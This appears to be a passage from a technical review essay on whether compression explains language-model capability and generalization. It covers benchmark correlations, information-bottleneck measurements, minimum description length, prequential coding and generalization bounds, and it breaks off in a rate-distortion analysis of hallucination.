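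Two further choices strengthened the correlation. Huang and colleagues left three Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because a statistical check suggested that these models had trained on material from two of the benchmarks. This was reasonable, since all three scored higher than their loss predicted. Huang and colleagues also changed the format of MMLU, which normally gives a model each question with four possible answers. They hid the options and took the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability as a continuation. When they restored the normal format, the correlation with compression became markedly weaker. Yi 34B rose from 55.0% to 76.4% and Falcon 7B fell from 41.9% to 27.7%, though neither model's loss on the web pages had changed.

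### Newer models and curved fits

*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) is the closest recent replication. It measured how well 80 base models compressed text from July 2026 in 14 categories, from fiction to physics papers, and compared the results on scientific papers and code with MMLU scores. The rank correlation was −0.884. Rank correlation compares only the order of the models on the two measures, so this result confirms that better compressors tend to score higher but doesn't test whether the relation is linear.

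Model size is an obvious rival explanation. Tan and colleagues found that a simple formula predicts most of the differences in compression from the number of parameters P, in billions:

compressed size, % of original = 3.200 · P^(−0.290) + 5.328

The formula gives about 8.5% for a model with one billion parameters and 7.0% for one with ten billion, and it accounts for 91.5% of the variation among the 80 models. Larger models also tend to know more, so part of the correlation with MMLU may come from size, which Tan and colleagues did not hold fixed. But size does not fully determine compression. The recent Qwen3.5 4B compresses the texts to 6.98% on average, while Llama 2 13B, which is three years older and three times larger, compresses them to 7.23%.

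For code, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, dispute the straight line. When they put several newer code models through the tests that Huang and colleagues had used, they found no clear correlation between bits per character and scores. Part of the trouble was the form of the answers. StarCoder2 3B, for example, returned 136 empty answers on one benchmark. Xuyang and colleagues therefore trained every model briefly on up to 4,995 examples of properly formatted answers, after which StarCoder2 3B returned only one. They then tested the models on a wider set of tasks, including repairing and explaining code, and got the best fit with

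log(score) = a − b · (bits per character)

where a and b are constants. On this curve, each saving of a given number of bits multiplies the score by the same factor, where on a straight line it would add the same number of points. The correlation was −0.956. Xuyang and colleagues suggest that Huang and colleagues saw a straight line because they looked at a short stretch of the curve.

Their evidence for the curve is suggestive. They report a typical error of 0.057 for the curve and 0.115 for a straight line, but these are hard to compare because the first appears to be in units of the logarithm of the score and the second in units of the score. The brief retraining might also have taught some models more than formatting. Still, a straight line can't hold everywhere, because scores can't exceed 100% and those of poorly trained models, which Huang and colleagues left out, are mostly noise.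 In the knowledge tests, their models ranged only from 0.527 to 0.649 bits per character, and many curves look straight over such a short range.

Other recent results also support a close relation, though not necessarily a linear one. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that benchmark scores from training runs of different sizes, with different ways of stretching a limited supply of data, all fall on one curve when plotted against loss on held-out text. But for one of its two groups of benchmarks, the "score" is the number of bits per byte the model needs to encode the correct answer, so log loss on one kind of text is predicting log loss on another. There are also exceptions like those already described, where the model with the lower loss does worse. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), a shallow, wide network had a clearly lower training loss than a deep, narrow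 one after the same 250 billion tokens, but did slightly worse on the benchmark tasks.

Bits per character is a code length that excludes the bits needed to describe the model, so it fails the first and third of the four tests, which require a quantity that can vary independently of log loss. It passes the second, since a large group of models with low loss and poor scores would have counted against the claim. On the fourth, it can be a better predictor than model size, but not a better one than log loss. These results are good evidence that log loss on suitable text measures what base models can do, but they are also compatible with rejecting the compression account entirely.

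### The information bottleneck

Each layer of a language model represents each token in a text as a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and the text before it. In *Learning Is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) argue that training is a form of lossy compression, in which these vectors come to keep what helps predict the text and lose the rest. They compare this to an MP3 file, which saves space by dropping sounds that people can't hear.

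To measure what a vector keeps, they use mutual information, written I(A; B). It is the number of bits by which learning A reduces our uncertainty about B, on average, and it is zero if A tells us nothing about B. Let X be the text up to some point, Z the vector the network computes there, and Y the text that follows. Conklin and colleagues define three quantities:

- Complexity, I(X; Z), is how much the vector tells us about the text so far.
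- Expressivity, I(Y; Z), is how much it tells us about the text to come.
- Optimality is expressivity divided by complexity, or the bits of useful information per bit kept.

Suppose the text so far is a single word, equally likely to be "cat", "cats", "dog" or "dogs". The next word is always "is" after a singular and "are" after a plural.

| What the vector keeps | Complexity, bits | Expressivity, bits | Optimality |
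| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The exact word | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Singular or plural | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat or dog | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Networks of the first and second kinds can both predict the next word perfectly. They would then have the same log loss but different optimality, so optimality is a further quantity under the first test.

The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced in 2000, is the problem of finding the best compromise between the two kinds of information. It asks for the representation Z that minimizes

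I(X; Z) − β · I(Y; Z)

where β sets how much a bit of useful information is worth. If β is close to zero, the best choice is to forget everything. If it is very large, the best choice is to keep everything that helps with prediction, whatever the cost. The solutions for all values of β trace a curve, or bound, that no representation can beat. In 2015 Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed that neural networks approach this bound in two phases. In the first, a network learns to predict, and expressivity rises. In the second, it sheds irrelevant information about the input, and complexity falls. They thought the second phase was what made networks generalize well.

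### What happens inside language models

Conklin and colleagues looked for these phases in OLMo2 7B, an open model whose developers published snapshots from throughout training. They ran each snapshot on 10,000 samples of web text. To estimate the information in the vectors, they chose 100 random reference directions, measured how closely each vector aligned with each one, and calculated the entropy of the resulting distribution. If vectors for the same token point in similar directions, and vectors for different tokens don't, the vectors carry a lot of information about the token.

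When Conklin and colleagues looked at single tokens, the 7B model followed the predicted course. Expressivity rose early in training. Then, as log loss began to level off, complexity fell while expressivity held roughly steady, and the model moved towards the bound. When they looked at sequences of three or four tokens, expressivity fell in the second phase too, so the network was also losing information useful for prediction.

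The 32B version also followed the two phases, but the 1B version completed only the first and then drifted slowly away from the bound. Of two models in the older Pythia family, the smaller (1.4 billion parameters) compressed, while the larger (6.9 billion) was still expanding late in training. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs enough parameters for its data, and that the larger Pythia model had not trained for long enough. Both explanations are plausible, but they came after the results. They would be more convincing if they correctly predicted which new models will compress.

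Conklin and colleagues then compared 47 finished models from six families on six benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, graduate-level science, competition mathematics, two kinds of reasoning, and following instructions. These are the rank correlations with the average score:

| Quantity | Correlation with average score |
| --- | --- |
| Complexity | −0.38 |
| Expressivity | 0.08 |
| Optimality | 0.52 |
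| Preference information | 0.76 |

Models closer to the bound scored higher on benchmarks, but the correlation was moderate (0.52) and varied with the task. Closeness to the bound had almost no correlation with how well models followed instructions (0.07). Higher-scoring models kept less information about the current token and more about the few tokens before it.

The strongest correlation, 0.76, is for a different quantity, preference information, which is how much a model's vectors reveal about whether human raters preferred or rejected a reply. Conklin and colleagues estimated it from a separate set of conversations. Models whose vectors kept more of this information tended to score higher, so the correlation is no evidence that discarding information helps. The raters may often have preferred replies because they were correct, in which case it isn't surprising that models whose vectors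 distinguish preferred from rejected replies also answer more benchmark questions correctly.

### Problems with the measurement

The definitions of complexity and expressivity refer to the whole text before and after a given point. Almost every long passage occurs only once, so nobody can estimate those quantities directly. Conklin and colleagues used sequences of one to four tokens instead, and the correlations in the table above use single tokens. If a model's vectors store a name from 300 tokens earlier, this version of complexity doesn't count that information.

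The bound is also looser than the true one, because text is partly unpredictable. Conklin and colleagues treat an optimality of 1 as perfect, since a vector can't contain more information about the future than about the past it came from. But suppose that, in the example with cats and dogs, the verb agrees with the noun only nine times in ten. A vector that keeps only "singular or plural" still has a complexity of 1 bit, but its expressivity drops to 0.53 bits. Its optimality is therefore 0.53 even though it keeps nothing irrelevant, and no other vector could reach 1 either. A model can thus fall some way short of the bound because the text is hard to predict, and the measure doesn't distinguish this from wasteful storage.

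It is also debatable whether the network really forgets anything. A network with no randomness almost always gives different inputs different vectors, so in principle we could recover each input from its vectors. A fall in measured complexity means that the vectors have become harder to tell apart using 100 reference directions. When Conklin and colleagues repeated the analysis with 50 directions, the values changed but the two phases remained. This makes the phases less likely to be an accident of the number of directions, but "forgetting" still refers only to distinctions lost at a chosen resolution.

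Researchers had already disputed whether the second phase, compression, matters. In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported both phases in small networks that recognized handwritten digits. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge two challenges to that work, both from 2019. Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that the compression phase can depend on the type of nonlinearity, the simple function that a network applies to its internal sums, and Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues showed that networks don't necessarily need to compress to generalize. Both phases occurred in OLMo2 7B, so they can occur in a large language model, but this doesn't answer the objection that a network may generalize without the second. OLMo2 1B gives the critics some support, because it is a working language model that never completed the second phase.

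### Other measures of internal compression

If compression inside the network explains ability, different ways of measuring it ought to give similar answers, and so far they don't. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, studied how models group concepts. They took 1,049 words in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments, in which people had rated how typical each item was of its category. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. They then sorted the vectors of more than 40 models into clusters and scored the clusters by adding two costs:

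score = I(item; cluster) + average squared distance from the centre of the cluster

Shani and colleagues score clusters by combining two terms, the information that the clusters keep about individual items and how much the items within a cluster differ. Lower scores are better. The models' clusters matched the human categories well above chance, but most models did poorly at matching human ratings of how typical an item is of its category. For text-generating models, the correlation between those ratings and the models' vectors was mostly below 0.15. The models' clusters still had better combined scores than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep details that make their concepts more flexible.

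The comparison favours the models because it uses distances between a model's own vectors, and the clustering method works by making those distances small. People drew up their categories without reference to the vectors, so we would expect those categories to score worse even if models and people organized concepts the same way. The finding about typicality doesn't have this problem.

Shani and colleagues also tested whether their compression score predicts ability. Among 13 models that had been through assistant training, the score's correlation with MMLU results was −0.20, which could easily be chance. Gemma 2 9B had the worst compression score of the 13 and the best MMLU result. With so few models, the test could have missed a fairly strong relation, but the result does not support the idea that tighter concepts make a model more capable.

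In *Compression Hacking*, Zang, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested a third measure on 18 models. A model counts as more compressed when its vectors fill a smaller volume, which depends on how widely they vary in each direction. Across model families, this measure had a correlation of 0.935 with model size but only 0.445 with ability. Zang and colleagues argue that the correlation with ability is weaker because the volume can be tiny when the vectors merely hardly vary in many unimportant directions. They call this "compression hacking".

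They proposed three corrected measures, whose correlations with ability range from 0.917 to 0.965. One of these weights each direction by how much the vectors vary along it. For a fixed total variation, this measure is highest when the vectors vary equally in all directions, which is exactly when the original measure is lowest. Both measures are called compression. If a high value of one and a low value of the other can each count as "more compressed", then the claim that "compression makes models capable" hardly rules anything out, and it fails the second test until someone chooses a measure in advance.

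Optimality, as Conklin and colleagues define it, does better on that test, because it has a fixed formula and predicts that models nearer the bound will score higher. It also passes the first test, but it has not passed the third, because Conklin and colleagues checked their correlations with the number of parameters held fixed but not with log loss held fixed. In OLMo2 7B, optimality kept rising as loss levelled off, but loss was still falling slowly, and many other things change during training. Optimality has not passed the fourth test either, because preference information predicted the same models' scores better, and optimality was not compared with log loss.

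The MIDAS models would be a good test of whether optimality matters in its own right, because they beat ordinary models on word problems at almost the same loss. If it does matter, their vectors should be closer to the bound. If they are no closer, something else must explain why the MIDAS models reason better.

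## Description length and generalization to new text

According to the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, the best model M of some data D is the one with the smallest total

L(M) + L(D | M)

or the bits for the model plus the bits for the data given the model. Extra detail in a model is worth having only if it saves more bits on the data than it costs.

This gives supporters of the compression account a way to explain generalization without restating the training objective. A model that stores its training text word for word has a very small L(D | M) but a very large L(M). A model with a small total must encode regularities in the text, and those tend to hold in new text too. The argument works only if language models have short descriptions. Supporters must also explain why training would produce such models, since the training objective contains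 only L(D | M).

### Memorizing random labels

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image-recognition networks on images with random labels. The networks learned the assigned label for every training image, although there was no rule to learn and they could only guess on new images. Their training loss was as low as that of networks trained on the correct labels.

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) explains how to use description length to distinguish the two kinds of network. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits in the MNIST training set, but only the sender has the labels. Without a model, sending each label takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so sending all 60,000 labels takes about 199,000 bits.

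If the labels are random, no model can noticeably reduce the 199,000 bits needed to encode them. There are fewer than 2^k strings shorter than k bits, so fewer than 2^k sets of labels can have codes that short, whatever code we use. The chance that a random set of labels has a code more than 21 bits shorter than the full 199,000 is less than one in a million. If a network has memorized the labels, encoding them takes almost no further bits, but describing the network must take nearly 199,000.

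For the correct labels, Blier and Ollivier needed only 4,100 bits to send the labels and the network together, and the network classified 99.5% of new images correctly. Two networks can therefore have the same training loss but total description lengths that differ almost fiftyfold.

### Raw and adjusted compression rates

The simplest way to measure L(M) is to add up the size of the parameters. Delétang and colleagues did this, counting 2 bytes per parameter, and got about 14,000% for Chinchilla 70B because its 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes and the Wikipedia text is only one gigabyte.

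| Model | Size of weights | Raw rate, % | Adjusted rate, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 6.4 MB | 17.0 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla 1B | 2 GB | 11.3 | 211.3 |
| Chinchilla 7B | 14 GB | 10.2 | 1,410.2 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 140 GB | 8.3 | 14,008.3 |

Delétang and colleagues report in their abstract that Chinchilla 70B compressed images to 43.4% of their original size and speech to 16.4%, but their table of results gives 48.0% and 21.0%. These are raw rates, which leave out the size of the model's weights. On either pair of figures, the model compressed images more than PNG did, and speech more than the audio format FLAC, which reached 30.3%.

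The adjusted rates depend heavily on the amount of text. Chinchilla's is about 14,000% mostly because its 140 gigabytes of weights are counted against only one gigabyte of text. The weights stay the same size however much text the model compresses, and for each gigabyte it saves 87 megabytes more than the small transformer. If both models kept the same raw rates on further text, Chinchilla would come out ahead after about 1,600 gigabytes. Its developers trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, or several thousand gigabytes, so it would come out ahead on that much text even by this crude count.

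Two bytes per parameter is also only an upper limit on L(M), since a shorter description might exist. Ordinary compression programs shorten the weights only slightly. When Delétang and colleagues ran gzip on the weights of a transformer with 38 million parameters, the file shrank to 92.2% of its original size. But a network can have a much shorter description that doesn't list its parameters.

### Prequential coding

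Instead of receiving the network, the receiver can build it. The method is called prequential coding, from "predictive" and "sequential", and goes back to the statistician Philip Dawid in 1984:

1. The sender and the receiver start with the same training program and the same untrained network.
2. The sender encodes the first block of text with the untrained network, and the receiver decodes it.
3. Both train their networks on that block. If they follow exactly the same steps, the two networks remain identical.
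4. The sender encodes the next block with the updated network, and the process repeats until the text ends.

At the end, the receiver has both the text and the trained network, although the sender transmitted none of the network's parameters. The description length is the size of the training program plus the sum of the network's losses on each block, measured before it trained on that block. Tommy He's compressor for the same gigabyte of Wikipedia works this way.

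Suppose we send a text of five million tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 65,536, in blocks of a million. An untrained network gives every token the same probability, so each token takes 16 bits to encode.

| Block | Bits per token on arrival | Bits per token with the final network | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
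| Total, millions of bits | 36 | 20 | 16 |

The whole transmission takes 36 million bits, plus the training program. A receiver who already had the final network would need only 20 million, so we can treat the other 16 million as the length of the network's description. This length doesn't depend on how many parameters the network has. If it had 100 million parameters of 16 bits each, sending them directly would take 1.6 billion bits, 20 times the size of the uncompressed text.

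If the five blocks were random tokens, each block would take 16 bits per token to encode, no matter how well the network had memorized the earlier blocks. The total would be 80 million bits, so there would be no compression. The final network might still have a training loss close to zero.

Blier and Ollivier compared several ways of sending the labels of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories, to a receiver who has the photographs:

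| Method | Bits for labels and network |
| --- | --- |
| No model | 166,000 |
| Sending every parameter at 32 bits | more than 428 million |
| Sending a network shrunk for use on small devices | more than 14 million |
| Variational coding | 89,000 |
| Prequential coding | 45,300 |

Variational coding sends each parameter only as precisely as necessary and trains the network to make the total description short. Only variational and prequential coding compress the labels, and prequential coding takes about half as many bits. Its weakness is that a large network predicts badly when it has seen little data. The best network for CIFAR-10 was beating random guessing by 1,000 photographs, but it took 5,000 to save enough bits to make up for its poor early predictions.

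Jack Rae, then a researcher at OpenAI, applied the same reasoning to language models in a 2023 talk, *Compression for AGI*. He argued that a large model's parameters don't add to the description length, because the receiver needs only the training program and the encoded text. This is a good answer to the 14,000% figure. The drawback is computing time, since the receiver has to repeat the entire training run to read the text.

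Ilya Sutskever made a more ambitious argument in another 2023 talk, *An Observation on Generalization*, to explain why training on unlabelled text helps with tasks that nobody trained the model to do. Lecture slides from Tsinghua University summarize it as a view of compression based on Kolmogorov complexity, where K(X) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the text X, and K(Y) is the same for the task data Y. An ideal compressor would encode both together in about K(X, Y) bits. This is less than K(X) + K(Y) if the two have anything in common, so the ideal compressor uses every regularity in the text that is relevant to the task. Sutskever regards large neural networks as approximations to that ideal. The argument shows why a very good compressor would be useful for new tasks, but it doesn't establish how much of the shared structure a particular network has found.

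### What the loss curve can explain

Prequential coding makes it plausible that large networks have short descriptions, but using those descriptions to explain generalization is close to circular. Each block's code length is the network's loss on that block before training on it. A short prequential code therefore means that the network generalized well from each block to the next throughout training. Blier and Ollivier acknowledge that the code's efficiency is "directly due to the generalization ability of the model at each time".

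The description length of the network alone, 16 million bits in the example, looks more like an independent quantity. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes it as the area under the loss curve and above the final loss. This area depends on the training method as well as the data, so a method that learned the same text faster would give a smaller figure. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) accordingly defines information relative to a learning algorithm. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), which uses the same subtraction, calls it useful for crude estimates but not rigorous.

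*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) supports the subtraction with a proof that, on average, the difference is at least as large as the description length of the trained parameters. The code used to measure that length gives shorter codewords to parameters that the training method is more likely to produce. The proof assumes that the network fits its training labels well but that its parameters don't reveal exactly which labels it was trained on, so it doesn't cover networks that fit poorly or memorize heavily.

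Yang and colleagues also trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, varying their depth and training settings. For each network, they added up the losses on images it had not yet trained on and subtracted its final loss on the training images. This difference had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalization gap, which is how much higher the loss is on new images than on training images. An existing estimate of how much information the weights hold about the training set had a correlation of only 0.25. The 0.92 correlation is partly due to the definitions, since the generalization gap is the same kind of difference, measured once at the end of training. Yang and colleagues have not yet tried the method on language models.

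### From short descriptions to guarantees

A different line of work proves that a model with a short description must generalize. Suppose that we measure a model's error rate on n training examples, drawn independently from some source, and want to know how much higher its error rate could be on new examples from the same source. The proof has three steps:

1. Take a single model, chosen before anyone has seen the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the probability that its true error rate exceeds its rate on the n examples by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²).
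2. Training chooses a model after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to hold for every model that training might have chosen. Before looking at the data, give each possible model a codeword, so that no codeword begins another. Allow a model whose codeword has K bits a failure probability of δ · 2^(−K). By the Kraft inequality, these probabilities add up to at most δ.
3. Set e^(−2nε²) equal to δ · 2^(−K) and solve for ε.

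With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the following then holds for all the models at once:

true error rate − training error rate ≤ √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

For a model that takes K = 1 million bits to describe and n = 100 million examples, the right-hand side is about 0.06, so the true error rate is at most about six percentage points above the training error rate. The choice of δ hardly matters, because even a one-in-a-million chance of failure adds only 14 to the 693,000 in the numerator. The guarantee works because there are few short codewords, so only a few models can have short descriptions, and it is unlikely that one of them fits a large sample by luck.

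A model with a long description might still generalize well, but the inequality can't be used to prove it. At 16 bits per parameter, a network with 124 million parameters takes about 2 billion bits to describe, and for 100 million examples the inequality allows a gap of up to 2.6. Error rates can't exceed 1, so a limit of 2.6 rules nothing out, and researchers call such a bound vacuous.

The guarantee also covers only new examples from the same source as the training data. Delétang and colleagues trained small transformers of three sizes on Wikipedia, and when used to compress images, all of them produced output larger than the original. The largest model compressed Wikipedia best but increased the size of images the most.

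### Bounds for language models

The inequality requires a loss with an upper limit, but log loss grows without limit as the probability a model gives the correct token approaches zero. Researchers therefore mix the model's probabilities with a small share of random guessing, which keeps every token's probability above a fixed minimum. They then multiply the right-hand side of the inequality by the width of the range of possible losses.

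Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, obtained the first generalization bounds for language models that were better than guessing. They treated each document as one example, which gave them far fewer examples than tokens, so they needed a very short description of the model. They trained GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, by adjusting a much smaller set of numbers than its 124 million parameters. A fixed random procedure turned these numbers into changes to the full network, so the description had to contain only the numbers, rounded and compressed, and a few settings.

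| Model | Guaranteed loss, bits per token | Measured loss on new documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, heavily compressed | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| GPT-2, ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 |
| Random guessing | 15.62 | 15.62 |

The compressed model has a much better guarantee than the ordinary GPT-2, but it performs much worse and often writes ungrammatical text. The bound proves that a language model can learn something that carries over to new documents, but it doesn't explain why the ordinary GPT-2 does so well.

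Lotfi and colleagues also shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, and the guarantees got worse, as we would expect if the short descriptions depend on the structure of the text. The four larger models they tried all had better guarantees than the smallest, and they concluded from this that larger models are more compressible. But the differences were slight, from 12.12 bits for the smallest model to 11.95 for the best, and the guarantees did not improve steadily with size.

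In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) treated each token as an example, using a version of the inequality that doesn't require the examples to be independent. This gave them enough examples that the descriptions of ordinary models were short by comparison. Rounded to 2 bits each, the parameters of Llama 2 70B take 140 billion bits, and the dataset had 1.2 trillion tokens, more than eight per bit. The model writes good text, and its bound was better than guessing.

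However, the new bound guarantees less than the old one because it covers only the contexts in the training data. It limits the average loss on new next tokens drawn from the true distribution at each point in the training text, but not the loss on a document with a new beginning. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many different tokens could follow most contexts, so a model can't do well on the new tokens just by remembering the ones in the training text.

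Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened this kind of bound and examined how it changes as models grow. They considered models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computing. Storing such a model at 3 bits per parameter takes 0.15 bits per token of training text. In their worked example, the training loss is about 2.9 bits per token, and the guaranteed loss is about 2.6 bits higher. The total of 5.5 bits is far below the 15.6 bits of random guessing, but the gap the bound allows is nearly as large as the training loss.

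Finzi and colleagues then estimated the information in the Pythia models from the area under their loss curves. This information grew roughly as the square root of the amount of training text. At that rate, a model with ten times as many parameters, trained on ten times as much text, contains only about three times as much information, so its description takes fewer bits per token. By this measure, larger models should have smaller generalization gaps. For the Pythia models, counting the rounded parameters still gave shorter descriptions. The two methods would give the same length between 20 and 30 billion parameters.

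### The order in which models learn

The minimum description length principle also suggests an order of learning. A model with a limited description length should use its bits on the patterns that most shorten the description of the data. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the Kolmogorov structure function, which gives the shortest possible L(D | M) for each limit on L(M). With a low limit, the best model contains only patterns that recur in almost every sentence, such as grammar. As the limit rises, it adds common facts, then rarer ones, and finally random details that don't help with new text.

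Nobody can compute the structure function, so Pan and colleagues studied a simplified language in which each sentence expresses one piece of knowledge in some grammatical form. The grammar has a fixed size, but the stock of knowledge keeps growing. The probability of the i-th most common piece of knowledge is roughly proportional to i^(−1/a), where a is a number between 0 and 1. Pan and colleagues proved that, after N sentences, the best possible learner's avoidable loss per sentence is at most about

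c₁ / N^(1−a) + c₂ / N

where the first term is for knowledge and the second for grammar, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. If a is 1/2, a hundred times as much text reduces the limit on avoidable loss from grammar a hundredfold, but the limit for knowledge only tenfold. Grammar should therefore come first. The first term also has the same form as the scaling laws that researchers have found for language models, in which loss falls as a power of the amount of data.

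A similar result holds for model size. If the model can hold only C bits about the knowledge, the lowest avoidable loss it can reach is proportional to C^(1−1/a). When a is 1/2, doubling the capacity halves the avoidable loss.

Pan and colleagues trained models on facts about individual people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. The models learned the common facts first, and smaller models learned only the common ones. Loss followed a power law in both data and model size. When every person appeared equally often, loss instead stayed almost flat as model size increased, dropped sharply at a critical size, and then levelled off. The theory doesn't cover equal frequencies, but the result supports the idea that the scaling laws reflect how unevenly facts occur in text.

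It is less clear that compression explains the order of learning. Common facts appear more often in training, so we would expect a model to learn them first even if it had unlimited capacity. Differences between small and large models are harder to explain this way, because how often a fact appears doesn't depend on model size. The theory also describes the best possible learner, and doesn't show that ordinary training behaves like one.

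Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, found a way to separate what a model saves by knowing rules from what it saves by memorizing. Their artificial language has 60 words, in six categories of ten. Each sentence contains one word from each of the categories A, B, C, D and E, in that order, with a word from category U either before or after them. This allows two million sentences, which gives two reference points:

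- A model that knows nothing needs 6 · log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits per sentence.
- A model that knows the grammar, but not which sentences it trained on, needs log₂ 2,000,000 = 20.93 bits.

If a model needs fewer than 20.93 bits for the sentences it trained on, it must have memorized something about them.

Wang and colleagues trained three small transformers on half of the possible sentences and tested them on sentences whose sequence of A-to-E words never occurred in training. At first, the code lengths of familiar and new sentences fell together towards 20.93 bits in all three networks. The smallest network stayed close to that level. In the two larger networks, the code length of familiar sentences later fell below 20.93 bits, while that of new ones rose. These two networks had learned the rule before memorizing sentences. This is an example of simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find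 simple solutions before complicated ones.

The minimum description length principle correctly predicts that the networks learn the grammar first and that the smallest one never memorizes the whole training set. The grammar is short, and knowing it saves 14.51 bits per sentence. Perfectly memorizing the training set would shorten the code to log₂ 1,000,000 = 19.93 bits per sentence, which saves only one more bit. It would also require a list of which 50,000 of the 100,000 possible A-to-E sequences occurred. That list takes about 100,000 bits, more than the smallest network, with only about 2,000 parameters, could hold.

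But the list saves one bit on each of a million sentences, which is ten times the number of bits needed to describe it. For a network large enough to memorize the training set, doing so gives the shorter total description, even though it makes the network worse at new sentences. The principle fails here because a short description of the training data helps with new data only if the new data follow the same regularities, and the test sentences come from a different source. Each A-to-E sequence in the training set appeared 20 times and the others never appeared, which is good evidence that the others aren't allowed.

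The networks also went through the training set 128 times. Developers usually repeat text far fewer times when they train a language model, so the later memorization may be less typical of real models than the early learning of rules.

### Where the preference for short descriptions comes from

The main objection to explaining generalization by description length is that training doesn't minimize the total description length, because the standard objective contains L(D | M) but no term for L(M). The same kind of network, trained in the same way, can learn real labels or memorize random ones. If training tends to find short descriptions when they exist, that must be because of the network's architecture or the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters.

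Adding L(M) to the objective doesn't necessarily help. Variational coding does this to aim for compression directly, yet in Blier and Ollivier's experiments it produced longer total descriptions and less accurate networks than ordinary training with prequential coding.

There is some evidence that both the architecture and the optimizer contribute to the preference for simplicity. Lotfi and colleagues, in their first paper, cite a finding that language models prefer simple sequences of numbers even when their parameters are still random, which suggests that the architecture contributes. The optimizer may contribute by favouring flat solutions, which may take fewer bits to write down. Wang and colleagues' networks learned the grammar first even though they were trained without weight decay or dropout, two common techniques for discouraging memorization. The preference therefore doesn't depend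 on those techniques, but the result doesn't show whether it comes from the architecture or the optimizer.

Developers also select for short descriptions without meaning to. When a model goes through its training text only once, each batch is new to it when the loss is computed, so the sum of these losses is the prequential code length of the text. Developers who keep the architectures and optimizers that learn fastest are therefore choosing those with the shortest prequential codes. This explains why successful training methods compress well, but not which of their properties make them do so.

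Finzi and colleagues acknowledge this limit on their results, writing that their argument from the loss curve "falls short of explaining why the complexity is low". If loss curves had a different shape, the same calculation would give a different answer.

Description length passes the first of the four tests, and it passes the second because a low total rules out a network that has only memorized random data. The third test is harder, because none of these studies changed a language model's description length while holding its loss fixed. An experiment could get closer by training models on contradictory answers that differ in how compactly a model can encode them, then seeing which answers the models give more often. On the fourth test, loss on new text is a strong alternative to description length, because it is easier to measure and predicts a model's performance on similar text more directly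 than any of these bounds.

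## Limited memory and hallucination

Ted Chiang's "blurry JPEG" essay (New Yorker, February 2023) opens with a photocopier that compressed the floor plan of a house and printed the same area for three rooms of different sizes. The numbers were legible, so the mistake was easy to miss. Chiang suggested that ChatGPT stores a similarly lossy copy of the web and fills the gaps with what Willison (2023), summarizing the essay, calls "grammatically correct interpolation".

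The computer scientist Lance Fortnow replied a week later on the blog Computational Complexity, in *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023). He thinks of everything people have written as one random example of what they could have written. Training removes the randomness, as a factory removes water from orange juice to make concentrate, and generation adds new randomness. A model doesn't need to reproduce the existing Wikipedia article on a topic, because many others would explain it just as well.

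Fortnow's picture fits wording better than facts. A biography can be worded in many good ways, but only one date of birth is correct. Nothing else in the text determines that date, so to a compressor it is as random as the choice between "big" and "large". If a model discards the date along with the rest of the randomness and later draws a new one, the biography reads fluently but gives the wrong date.

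Neither analogy predicts which errors a model will make. A model that is short of memory could retain nothing about a birthday and answer "I don't know", retain part of it and answer "in autumn", or confidently name the wrong day. Guo and Li (2026) raise this objection to earlier compression accounts in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, and try to derive the kind of error from the memory limit.

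### The least memory per fact

They use rate-distortion theory, which Shannon developed in 1959. Here it gives the minimum number of bits per fact needed to keep the average error, on a chosen measure, below a given level.

Guo and Li imagine a huge universe of plausible claims, such as every pairing of a person with a date. A small random subset are facts, and the rest count as false. The model has seen all the facts in training, and it gives each claim a confidence between 0 and 1. With enough memory it would make no mistakes. Its memory budget is the mutual information between its parameters and the set of facts.

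They proved that when facts are a tiny share of the universe, the least memory per fact is

KL(F ‖ N) = Σ F(x) · log₂ (F(x) / N(x))

where F(x) is the share of facts that get confidence x, and N(x) is the share of non-facts that get it. This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the cross-entropy of the two distributions minus the entropy of F. It is zero if facts and non-facts get the same scores, and it grows as the scores separate.

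If log loss is the measure of error, exactly one pattern of scores makes the best use of a limited memory. All facts get the same high confidence. A share q of the non-facts get that confidence too, and the rest get zero. The sum then has a single term:

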